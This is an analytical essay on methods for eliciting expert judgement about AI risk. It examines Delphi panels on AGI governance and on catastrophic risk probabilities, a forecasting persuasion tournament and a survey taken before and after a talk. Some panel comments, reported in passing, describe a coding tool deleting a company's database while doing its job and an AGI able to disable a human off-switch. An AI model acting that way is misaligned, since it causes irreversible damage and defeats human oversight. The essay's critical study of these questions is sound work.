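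That questionnaire was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023, and 338 people from 65 countries signed in, of whom 229 answered at least one question. Participants rated 41 possible requirements for governing non-military AGI, and the organisers ranked these by the share of people who gave each a 9 or a 10. The highest share, 75%, was for the requirement that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention. National licensing, on which much of the proposed system depended, reached only 39%. A requirement could have wide support and still score zero, if everybody rated it 8. One participant liked the idea of placing UN governance software inside every AGI but rated it 7 because it seemed unrealistic, which had the same effect on its share as a 1.

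Participants also rated the effectiveness of five models for global governance, from "very high" to "very low". The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, so some differ by a point from those of the Millennium Project, which added rounded percentages.

| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi-stakeholder body assisted by narrow AI systems | 50% | 30% | 20% | 179 |
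| UN AGI agency that shares functions with other UN and trade bodies | 46% | 29% | 24% | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% | 187 |
| Most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 23% | 36% | 180 |
| UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% | 190 |

Only nine percentage points separate the first model from the last, so the order means little. The panel divided most sharply over the chips, which is more informative. According to the Millennium Project's summary, most of the panel agreed that governance must be both global and national, while "some" preferred a decentralised system with less regulation. Yet the decentralised model did almost as well as the UN agency. The panel may have split into two opposed camps, or many members may have thought both models could work. To show which, the organisers would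 need to report how the people who favoured one model rated the other.

The comments give reasons for these divisions, many of them about enforcement. Critics of a UN agency pointed to the poor record of international controls on land mines, drugs and nuclear weapons, even though inspectors can see these. Supporters replied, in effect, that a global threat leaves no alternative. On the chips, one participant argued that anyone with a high-end gaming computer can already build AI systems, so supervising a few centres would achieve nothing. Another feared that countries outside the treaty would develop AGI without regulation. The first objection depends on how much computing power an AGI would need, which is partly a technical question and a plausible crux. The second depends on whether the major powers would join. An organiser could have turned each objection into a new item.

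Participants raised objections even to popular safeguards. Some warned that switching off an AGI could do serious damage if a hospital depended on it, and that attackers might exploit the switch. One suggested shutting down separate modules instead. One participant thought requiring users to keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, was a good way to find the causes of failures, but another thought it could easily lead to violations of privacy.

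Participants clearly read some of each other's remarks. When one wrote that a superintelligent AI might emerge by stealth, another agreed and said that this was why governments needed early indicators. But the Millennium Project published only the final answers, so its results don't show who changed a rating or why. For example, 60% of participants gave a 9 or 10 to the requirement that an AGI respect Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from science fiction. One participant objected that Asimov himself repeatedly showed the laws to be insufficient and contradictory. The other participants may have read this and been unmoved, or most of them may have already answered and never come back.

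Rounds make this easier to establish because all members see the same feedback at the same point. In a real-time Delphi, early participants see little feedback and late ones may see a great deal, so a few forceful comments in the first week can influence hundreds of answers. An organiser can recover much of the lost information by hiding other people's contributions until a member has submitted a first rating, and by keeping a dated record of each revision and the comments shown at the time.

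Readers cannot tell from either format whether a rating is sincere. One participant in the Millennium Project's exercise gave a 10 to monitoring for early signs of superintelligence mostly because "scoring this highly makes it more likely those discussions will happen". A panelist who rates proposals to influence the result may also revise those ratings for the same reason, and the revision would look the same as a change of mind.

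## Asking experts for the probability of catastrophic harm

The European and American panels rated policies, whereas Saeri and colleagues asked their panel of 272 experts how probable it was that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran this Delphi in three rounds between September and November 2025 and published it in June 2026. News reports mostly repeated one result, that 18 of 24 risks from AI had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. That result is about averages, so it doesn't show how many of the experts would agree with it.

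### Rating 24 risks

The team invited 826 people from its own database and from panelists' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. As many as 109 others may have joined the panel through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, for which the team could not track response rates. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk, and 228 met both criteria. Universities employed 45% of those who named an employer. Only nine worked at companies that develop the most advanced AI.

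The 24 risks came from MIT's catalogue and ranged from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. Members rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A member who expected substantial harm but couldn't rule out catastrophic harm might put 60 points on "substantial" and 5 on "catastrophic".

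Members' answers were conditional forecasts for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Members also rated how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 economic sectors were to each risk, and how responsible each type of actor was for addressing it.

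Between rounds, members received histograms of the panel's ratings and one another's anonymous comments, with a summary at the top. The team published one example, which covered the risk of AI systems pursuing goals in conflict with human ones. It had a summary written by an AI system and 12 comments, although 125 members claimed expertise in that risk. At least one member quoted a line from the summary and argued against it.

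All three rounds were completed by 214 members (79%). It is hard to tell how far they changed their minds, because none of the supplement's 14 files compares ratings between rounds. The supplement does include some members' explanations of their revisions. One had rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems, and changed this to highly vulnerable after reading the other comments. Another moved away from the group, raising several ratings for overreliance on AI because the rest of the panel seemed to be underestimating it. Others kept their ratings and defended them. The team chose these excerpts partly for their variety and clarity, so counting them would not show which reaction was common. The survey also filled in members' previous answers, which saved them time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it, so stable ratings are weak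 evidence of conviction.

### The leading results

The table gives the mean probability of a catastrophe by 2030 for the five risks where it was highest among the published figures.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Members claiming expertise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
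| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment (AI acting against human goals) | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI race | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

With mitigations, the estimated probability of catastrophic harm stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). It stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks.

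The drop between the two columns does not estimate the effect of any particular policy. The team kept its description of the mitigations short because it feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. It acknowledges that members may therefore have imagined different policies. One member who rated misalignment expected much of the benefit to come from slower AI progress and compulsory security at AI companies. Another, who rated the devaluation of human work, had only low-cost steps in mind. Larger risks could also show larger drops because their estimates started higher.

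The team's own list of the five most severe risks differs from the table because the team ranked risks by expected severity. Its list includes false information, at 12.8%, and leaves out misalignment, at about 17%. To calculate expected severity, the team numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and weighted each by its probability. Moving ten percentage points of probability from "negligible" to "severe" raises this score by 0.3, but moving ten points from "severe" to "catastrophic" raises it by only 0.1. If a severe loss is $1 billion and a catastrophic one is $100 billion, the first change adds about $0.1 billion to the expected loss and the second adds $9.9 billion. A risk that causes serious harm fairly reliably can therefore outrank one that is more likely to be catastrophic. For someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes, the probabilities of catastrophic harm are more useful than the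 severity ranking.

### Reading a mean and its interval

The mean of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities doesn't show whether members agreed, since half of them could have said 3% and half 40%. The published interval doesn't measure how far they differed either, though it can look as if it does.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% interval for the mean runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The team calculated it by bootstrapping: they repeatedly drew new samples from the panel's answers and took the mean of each. The interval shows how much the mean might have varied if the team had recruited a different set of similar experts. It doesn't show the range of individual answers, which could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. Four times as many raters would roughly halve the interval's width, even if they disagreed just as much.

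A reader can, however, estimate the spread of opinion from the interval. It extends about 6.2 points on either side of the mean, and a 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error is about 3.2 points. Multiplying that by the square root of the number of raters, 84, gives a standard deviation of about 29 points, which is larger than the mean of 21%. (If some of the 84 didn't rate the risk, the standard deviation is a little lower.) Since nobody can answer below zero, a spread that wide is possible only if some members answered around 60% or higher.

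Suppose 63 panel members say 4% and 21 say 72%. The mean is 21%, with an interval of about 15% to 27%, almost exactly as published. But the median is 4%, and three-quarters of the panel put the risk below 10%. The real answers surely didn't fall into two such neat groups, but the finding that 18 risks exceed 10% still doesn't show that most of the relevant experts put any one of them above 10%. An organiser can prevent this confusion by printing the median and the share of members above 10% next to each mean.

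The team's charts need similarly careful reading because they average the members' distributions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article in an Australian trade publication, presents the wide spread of probability as doubt about how large the harm would be. That may be right, but the charts can't establish it. The average would look the same whether every member was unsure and split their points evenly between "substantial" and "catastrophic", or the members firmly disagreed, with half putting all their points on "substantial" and half putting all theirs on "catastrophic".

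GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, reports that the researchers warn against combining the probabilities into one figure. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. That calculation does not apply here because the categories overlap. A cyberattack by an AI system with dangerous capabilities could belong under several of them, and different members rated each category.

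### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democracy. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, a blackout across several countries or a global loss of privacy. Taken literally, the first two thresholds equate one death with $100,000. The team admits that the examples at each level may not be equally severe across areas.

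The threshold, which TechTarget called deliberately high, is high for deaths but much less so for money. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after six people tested the questionnaire, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. This left a gap in the scale, since severe losses still ended at $10 billion. One member asked where to put a loss between the two figures.

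The comments suggest that members applied the financial threshold in different ways. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, that would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. Several others treated $20 billion a year as the threshold, apparently because that comes to $100 billion over five years, and argued that scams or cyberattacks involving AI had already passed it. On that reading, the probability of catastrophe is close to 100%, whereas a member who pictured one event that killed a million people would give a much lower figure. One member also asked whether to count all the harm from an AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Part of the wide spread in the answers may therefore come from members reading the definition differently, which the organisers could have reduced by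 specifying whether losses accumulate and what to compare them with.

The threshold also affects the study's main policy argument. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's public summary, argues that most established risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require action. Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, made the comparison with nuclear power and aviation in the press release. The argument is convincing if members were thinking of a million deaths, but weaker if they were thinking of $100 billion in fraud spread across the world economy, which is closer to the losses governments already tolerate. The ratings don't show which kind of harm members had in mind, so the argument needs separate probabilities for deaths and for financial losses.

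Comparisons with forecasts of human extinction are even less secure. IDM mentions the study alongside an earlier forecast of about 3% for extinction from AI this century. A person could consistently give 20% for an outcome that passes the MIT threshold and far less than 3% for extinction, because an outcome can pass that threshold without killing anybody. Saeri and colleagues warn that forecasting tournaments are hard to compare with their study, since one of them set its threshold at 800 million deaths. They also argue that their figures are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, citing a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is a loose check, because even 20% and 2% are within an order of magnitude of each other.

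### Where the experts diverged

On severity, panel members disagreed most sharply over how many points to put on "catastrophic". The median expected-harm scores were mostly around "substantial". Saeri and colleagues report more disagreement about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks like cybercrime, where experts can base their estimates on past losses.

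The comments on misalignment suggest reasons for this. One member extrapolated from recent progress and expected AI systems by 2030 to complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, long enough to carry out a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a limited goal such as profit, and therefore predicted many smaller harms. Others doubted that AI has goals at all. A critic replied that a coding tool that deletes a company's database while doing its job is already pursuing a goal in conflict with a human one. Evidence will eventually help resolve the disagreement about task length, which is about a forecast. The two sides of the dispute about goals might already agree about what the coding tool will do, because they disagree partly about what the word "goal" means.

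Members also counted causes differently. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low probability because they thought its harms belonged under other risks. Both positions are reasonable, but averaging them produces a number with no clear meaning. If a list includes both causes and effects, the organiser has to tell members where to count the harm.

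Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over vulnerability as mostly factual. More evidence could show, for example, how much a sector depends on AI. But some of the comments are about what the question means, which evidence about attacks or regulators wouldn't settle. The study defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure to a risk and sensitivity to the harm. One member objected to the panel's high rating for users because they thought users suffer from an attack on an AI system but aren't exposed to it. Another thought that regulators couldn't be vulnerable to governance failure because they were the ones who had failed.

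The disagreement over responsibility is mostly about values, as the team says. One member compared AI to a knife and argued that the user, not the manufacturer, is responsible for a stabbing. Another compared it to social media and wanted to hold the platforms responsible because they saw them as the best place to intervene. Members also disagreed about regulators, who received high ratings overall, but whom one member rated minimally responsible for fraud, reasoning that judges aren't responsible for crimes. Evidence could still reduce some of the disagreement. Members disagreed about whether the developer of a general-purpose model can prevent it from spreading misinformation, and the study's definition of responsibility included capability along with obligation and causal influence. Separate ratings for the three would have shown which of them divided the panel.

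Members disagreed about whose harm they were rating under AI welfare, the risk of mistreating AI systems that might be able to suffer. One considered suffering in AI systems extremely improbable but potentially worse than all factory farming. Another thought current systems probably had no welfare to protect and expected the harm to come from people who wrongly believed otherwise. The actors on the list were all people or institutions, so nobody could rate an AI system as vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the subject is unimportant.

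Agreement was strongest at the top of the scale. Among the combinations of actor and risk that the panel rated "extremely vulnerable" on the median, 81% met the consensus rule, compared with 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable". Part of this contrast may come from the scale itself, since people who differ over just how extreme a vulnerability is must all choose 5. (The supplement gives a slightly looser version of the rule, with more than 50% of answers on the median instead of 60%. None of the five European results tested earlier would pass that version either.)

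The whole panel was asked to choose, from 24 risks, up to three that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% and centralisation of power by 23.5%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%, so these were real preferences, but not much more than a quarter of the panel chose any one risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity.

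### Who gave the answers

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and people who choose to study a particular risk may be especially worried about that one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They reply that generalists lack the technical knowledge to tell 24 risks apart. This is a good reason to ask specialists which risks are worse, but a weaker reason to trust the probabilities they give.

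Even comparing the risks with each other is difficult, because the 34 people who rated environmental harm were mostly not among the 120 who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If one group was generally more pessimistic, its risk would rank higher for that reason alone. An organiser could check for this by comparing two risks using only the people who rated both. The organiser could also ask a random subset of members to rate risks outside their field, then compare specialists' answers with those of their colleagues.

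The paper lists 188 authors, many of whom were also panelists. This lets readers see who took part, and credit may have encouraged people to finish a long questionnaire. But it also gives many of the experts whose judgement the paper reports a stake in how it is received. The MIT AI Risk Initiative discloses the overlap, but the paper doesn't discuss it among its limitations. TechTarget quotes Andrew Gamino-Cheong, of the AI governance company Trustible, on the study's most striking conclusion and identifies him as a participant without mentioning that he is also an author, so his comment may look more independent than it is. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, and two of its employees joined the panel. The team says the bank had no influence on the data, analysis or reporting.

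### What later users kept

Journalists misreported the panel's mean probabilities in different ways. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, mistaking a mean probability for a share of the panel. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that could kill millions. The panel had estimated the chance that such capabilities would cause a catastrophe, not the chance that AI would gain them, and the catastrophe could have been purely financial.

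NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gave the probabilities to a decimal place without intervals. It listed false information as the last of the top five risks, at 12.8%, although misalignment had a higher probability. It said information, finance and national security faced "extreme" risk levels, but the panel had rated how vulnerable these sectors would be to each risk. IDM kept more of the disagreement than most, reporting that the experts "scattered rather than agreed" on their top concerns.

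The team's public summary is more careful about means and reports that members disagreed more about moderately vulnerable sectors than about extreme ones, but it omits the sharp division over catastrophic outcomes. It also claims that the experts "point to" three implications, including rules with enforcement and international coordination, though the team itself argued for these from the ratings. Some panelists called for regulation in their comments, but the questionnaire had no question about which measures would work or which ones governments should adopt.

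*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared the panel's ratings with 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals that never became law. Saeri, Slattery and Thompson worked on both this study and the panel study. An AI model classified which risks and sectors each document covered. Finance and health care received relatively little attention even though the panel had rated them highly vulnerable. Hung and colleagues caution that this doesn't show a failure of regulation, partly because their collection excludes general laws that also apply to AI.

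Their method reduces the panel's opinion to one vulnerability score for each pair of risk and sector. They rescale the score from 0 to 1, then subtract the sector's share of the documents that mention the risk. A positive result means that the sector gets less attention than its vulnerability would suggest. To obtain one figure per sector, they square the 24 results, average them and take the square root. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, but it also removes the sign, so too much attention and too little count equally. (Most of the differences are positive, which limits the damage.)

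The single score also hides disagreement. Suppose half the panel rates a sector 1 for vulnerability to some risk and the other half rates it 5. The score is 3, which becomes 0.5 after rescaling. If half the documents on that risk mention the sector, the difference is zero, and federal attention appears to match expert opinion exactly. Yet half the experts would think the sector gets far too much attention, and half would think it gets far too little. Hung and colleagues repeat their analysis without AI welfare, the risk whose meaning the panel couldn't agree on. They could test the other 23 risks by recalculating each sector's score with the panel's upper and lower quartiles and checking whether finance and health care still stand out.

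## Forecasters who try to persuade each other

None of these Delphi panels rewarded members for accurate answers or for reasons that changed other people's minds. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered money for both. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. (A post on the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the institute counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two numbers are probably the wrong way round.)

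### Paying for accuracy and persuasion

Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts. They revised their forecasts over four stages, and each team wrote a joint rationale summarising its members' arguments. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), asked teams for explanations that would persuade others to change their views "in the right direction". Without that condition, a prize for persuasion would reward a skilful advocate of a false claim. Organisers can check whether views moved in the right direction on questions that resolve within two or three years, but not on questions about 2100.

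Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses the further difficulty that nobody can collect a prize for having predicted human extinction.

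For forecasts beyond 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and FRI scored them on the accuracy of those predictions. Suppose a participant puts extinction at 20% but predicts medians of 0.5% for superforecasters and 4% for experts. If the actual medians are 0.38% and 3%, she scores well, and her own 20% doesn't affect her score. Because the score directly measures only how well she understands other people's views, she has no reason to hide an unusual opinion, but she also gets no reward for a correct one. FRI had some evidence that people who predict others' views well are also more accurate on short-range questions, but none that they are more accurate about the distant future.

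The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament, with separate figures for the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores. FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 88 |
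| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 29–30 |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 1.82% | 0.088% | 16 |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 3% | 0.24% | 5 |

The groups converged little after extensive debate, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, so the gap between them was probably about as wide at the start as at the end.

In both groups, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, but this is only weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. The two groups predicted the experts' views equally well, and superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. There were also only five people in the group of best-scoring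 experts.

### Where the gap comes from

In their rationales, the teams wrote at length about how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara. Another compared remote tribes to raccoons, which a hostile AI would have no reason to hunt down. These arguments help to explain why both groups thought extinction less likely than catastrophe, but they explain little of the difference between the groups. The experts' median probability was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, though this is crude because a ratio of medians needn't match any one person's reasoning. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

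On that question, teams often drew opposite conclusions from similar facts. Some participants thought the growing interest in AI safety would produce breakthroughs, and others thought safety research was falling behind. People with low forecasts pointed to past predictions of advanced AI that had failed, and people with high forecasts pointed to recent progress that had exceeded predictions. One team reported that its optimists expected regulation to develop if AI became dangerous, while its pessimists didn't think regulation was possible.

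Hadshar lists these arguments but does not count how many people in each group accepted them, so the list does not show which arguments account for the gap. Teams also made mistakes in their summaries. One listed as a reason for a lower forecast the idea that an AI might make the planet uninhabitable by cooling it to suit its computers.

Conditional forecasts give better evidence. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. Among respondents, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% under this condition, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. If the groups had differed mainly over whether AGI was coming, the condition should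 have brought them much closer together.

The result depends on how advanced AI is defined. FRI also asked about transformative AI, which it defined by a year in which world economic output exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%. On that assumption the medians were 1% and 3%, a ratio of only three. The result also depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. When forecasters were asked to assume AGI, the ratio between the groups fell, but the difference grew from about two percentage points to five. With no more than 23 experts answering, neither result is firm enough to show how much of the gap comes from expectations about when advanced AI will arrive.

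The groups were closer on some practical questions. FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several threats to humanity, and both groups gave the largest share to AI. FRI also asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these threats, and the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons in their final answers. They may have thought that AI deserved less money in total than nuclear weapons but was more underfunded at the time. A reader who saw only the median extinction forecasts would probably have expected the groups to disagree more about the extra $10,000.

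### Did participants engage with the arguments?

The main objection to the tournament is that many participants spent little time on the arguments about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that the persuasion was spread over 59 questions, with each person asked by the organisers to focus on at least 15. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable.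 McCluskey suspected that this person had similar doubts that they never got round to discussing.

Other participants described low effort in comments under Hadshar's post. One said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Another remembered somebody forecasting that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. A few absurd answers hardly affect a median, but using the median doesn't make up for people not reading the arguments.

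In its post, FRI replies in part that participants spent a long time thinking and writing about their forecasts compared with people who answer surveys. That is true of the tournament as a whole, but it had 59 questions, so participants could still have spent little time on AI. Astral Codex Ten adds that FRI called back a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, to ask whether they wanted to change their minds, and most did not. This tested whether news had changed their views, but FRI did not take them through the arguments again in more depth. FRI's stronger reply was a follow-up project on AI alone, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, in which two opposed camps still ended far apart.

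Two other explanations for the gap concern the experts. A commenter noted from FRI's full report that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the experts may have been more worried than their profession as a whole. The same commenter noticed that the background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%, and suspected that experts had stayed close to that number. Superforecasters saw the same material, so this explains the gap only if they were better at ignoring it. Organisers can reduce the problem by withholding earlier estimates until everyone has made a first forecast.

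### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. (The total is larger than McCluskey's 59, presumably because it counts the parts of a question separately.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

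| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results are less independent than they look, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong on all of them. An early result on the olympiad question also had to count against the sceptics, because a forecaster who expected a gold medal in 2035 was wrong as soon as an AI system won one, while a forecast of a medal by 2028 could not be proved wrong before then.

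The experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. Perhaps the experts tended to expect faster technological change in general, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

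Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Most individuals did not beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, but the median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

FRI then compared each person's accuracy with their long-range estimates of risk. The correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so on this evidence the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest. Many of the 38 questions weren't about AI, so accuracy about AI could still be related to estimates of AI risk. The experts, who gave higher estimates of risk, did better on the AI questions alone, while people who gave lower estimates did better on reciprocal scoring. Neither measure is a good test of who is right about extinction, since someone can predict a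 benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about what a more capable system would do.

### A standing panel

The tournament recorded opinion as of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. Panelists answer a new set of questions about once a month and write rationales for their forecasts. FRI also repeats some questions to see how opinion changes.

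Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of these rationales to find the mechanisms behind fast and slow forecasts of AI progress. They also measured how much of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and how much from each person's own uncertainty. The averaged charts from the MIT Delphi could not separate the two. Across LEAP's questions, each accounted for roughly half. Even if exchanging views removed all disagreement, experts would therefore still be quite uncertain about what will happen.

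One source of disagreement among the experts is whether AI will speed up its own development. Some expect AI-driven improvements in AI research to cause an explosion of capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute devoted its fourth set of questions to this, and its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) asked for forecasts of AI research, company hiring and the building of large data centres. This is a sensible way to follow up a rationale because it turns a general argument into predictions that people can check.

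Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Yet the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth set of questions, in which FRI asked when AGI would arrive and what would enable or block it. FRI also repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040.

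A forecast date for AGI is easy to misread if it assumes that AGI will arrive. Suppose a panel gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming that it does, a median arrival year of 2060. These figures imply about a 35% chance of AGI by 2060 (half of 70%) and a 50% chance somewhat later, but a reader who overlooks the assumption will take 2060 as the year when the chance reaches 50%. A second panel with a conditional date of 2055 isn't necessarily more confident that AGI will arrive, because the date leaves out the chance that it never does.

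One LEAP question asked panelists to forecast their own future opinions, and FRI misreported the answers. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match. FRI reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, including a 23% chance of the rapid one. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), pointed out the mismatch, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explained it in more detail. Somebody who is certain that progress will fall between "moderate" and "rapid" might expect 60% of panelists to choose "moderate" and 40% to choose "rapid", without believing that rapid progress has a 40% chance. Comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* show that FRI corrected its report.

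### Who moves after a public talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a study at Harvard University, gives some indication of who changes their mind on hearing the case for AI risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

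The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The counts below come from the published percentages.

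| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | Up | Same | Down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The one person who had heard nothing about the arguments also raised their estimate. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, but admit that two people lowering their estimates is little evidence of a trend. The difference between newcomers and people who knew the subject well is more convincing, especially since familiarity did not correlate significantly with estimates before the talk.

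The survey asked about familiarity only after the event. Listeners who had just changed their minds might have decided that they had known less than they thought, which would produce some of the same pattern. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have given higher answers because they felt social pressure to agree with the speaker, who is one of the study's two authors. Newcomers' confidence also rose, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They may have learned something true, but a persuasive speaker can also make people more confident without teaching them anything.

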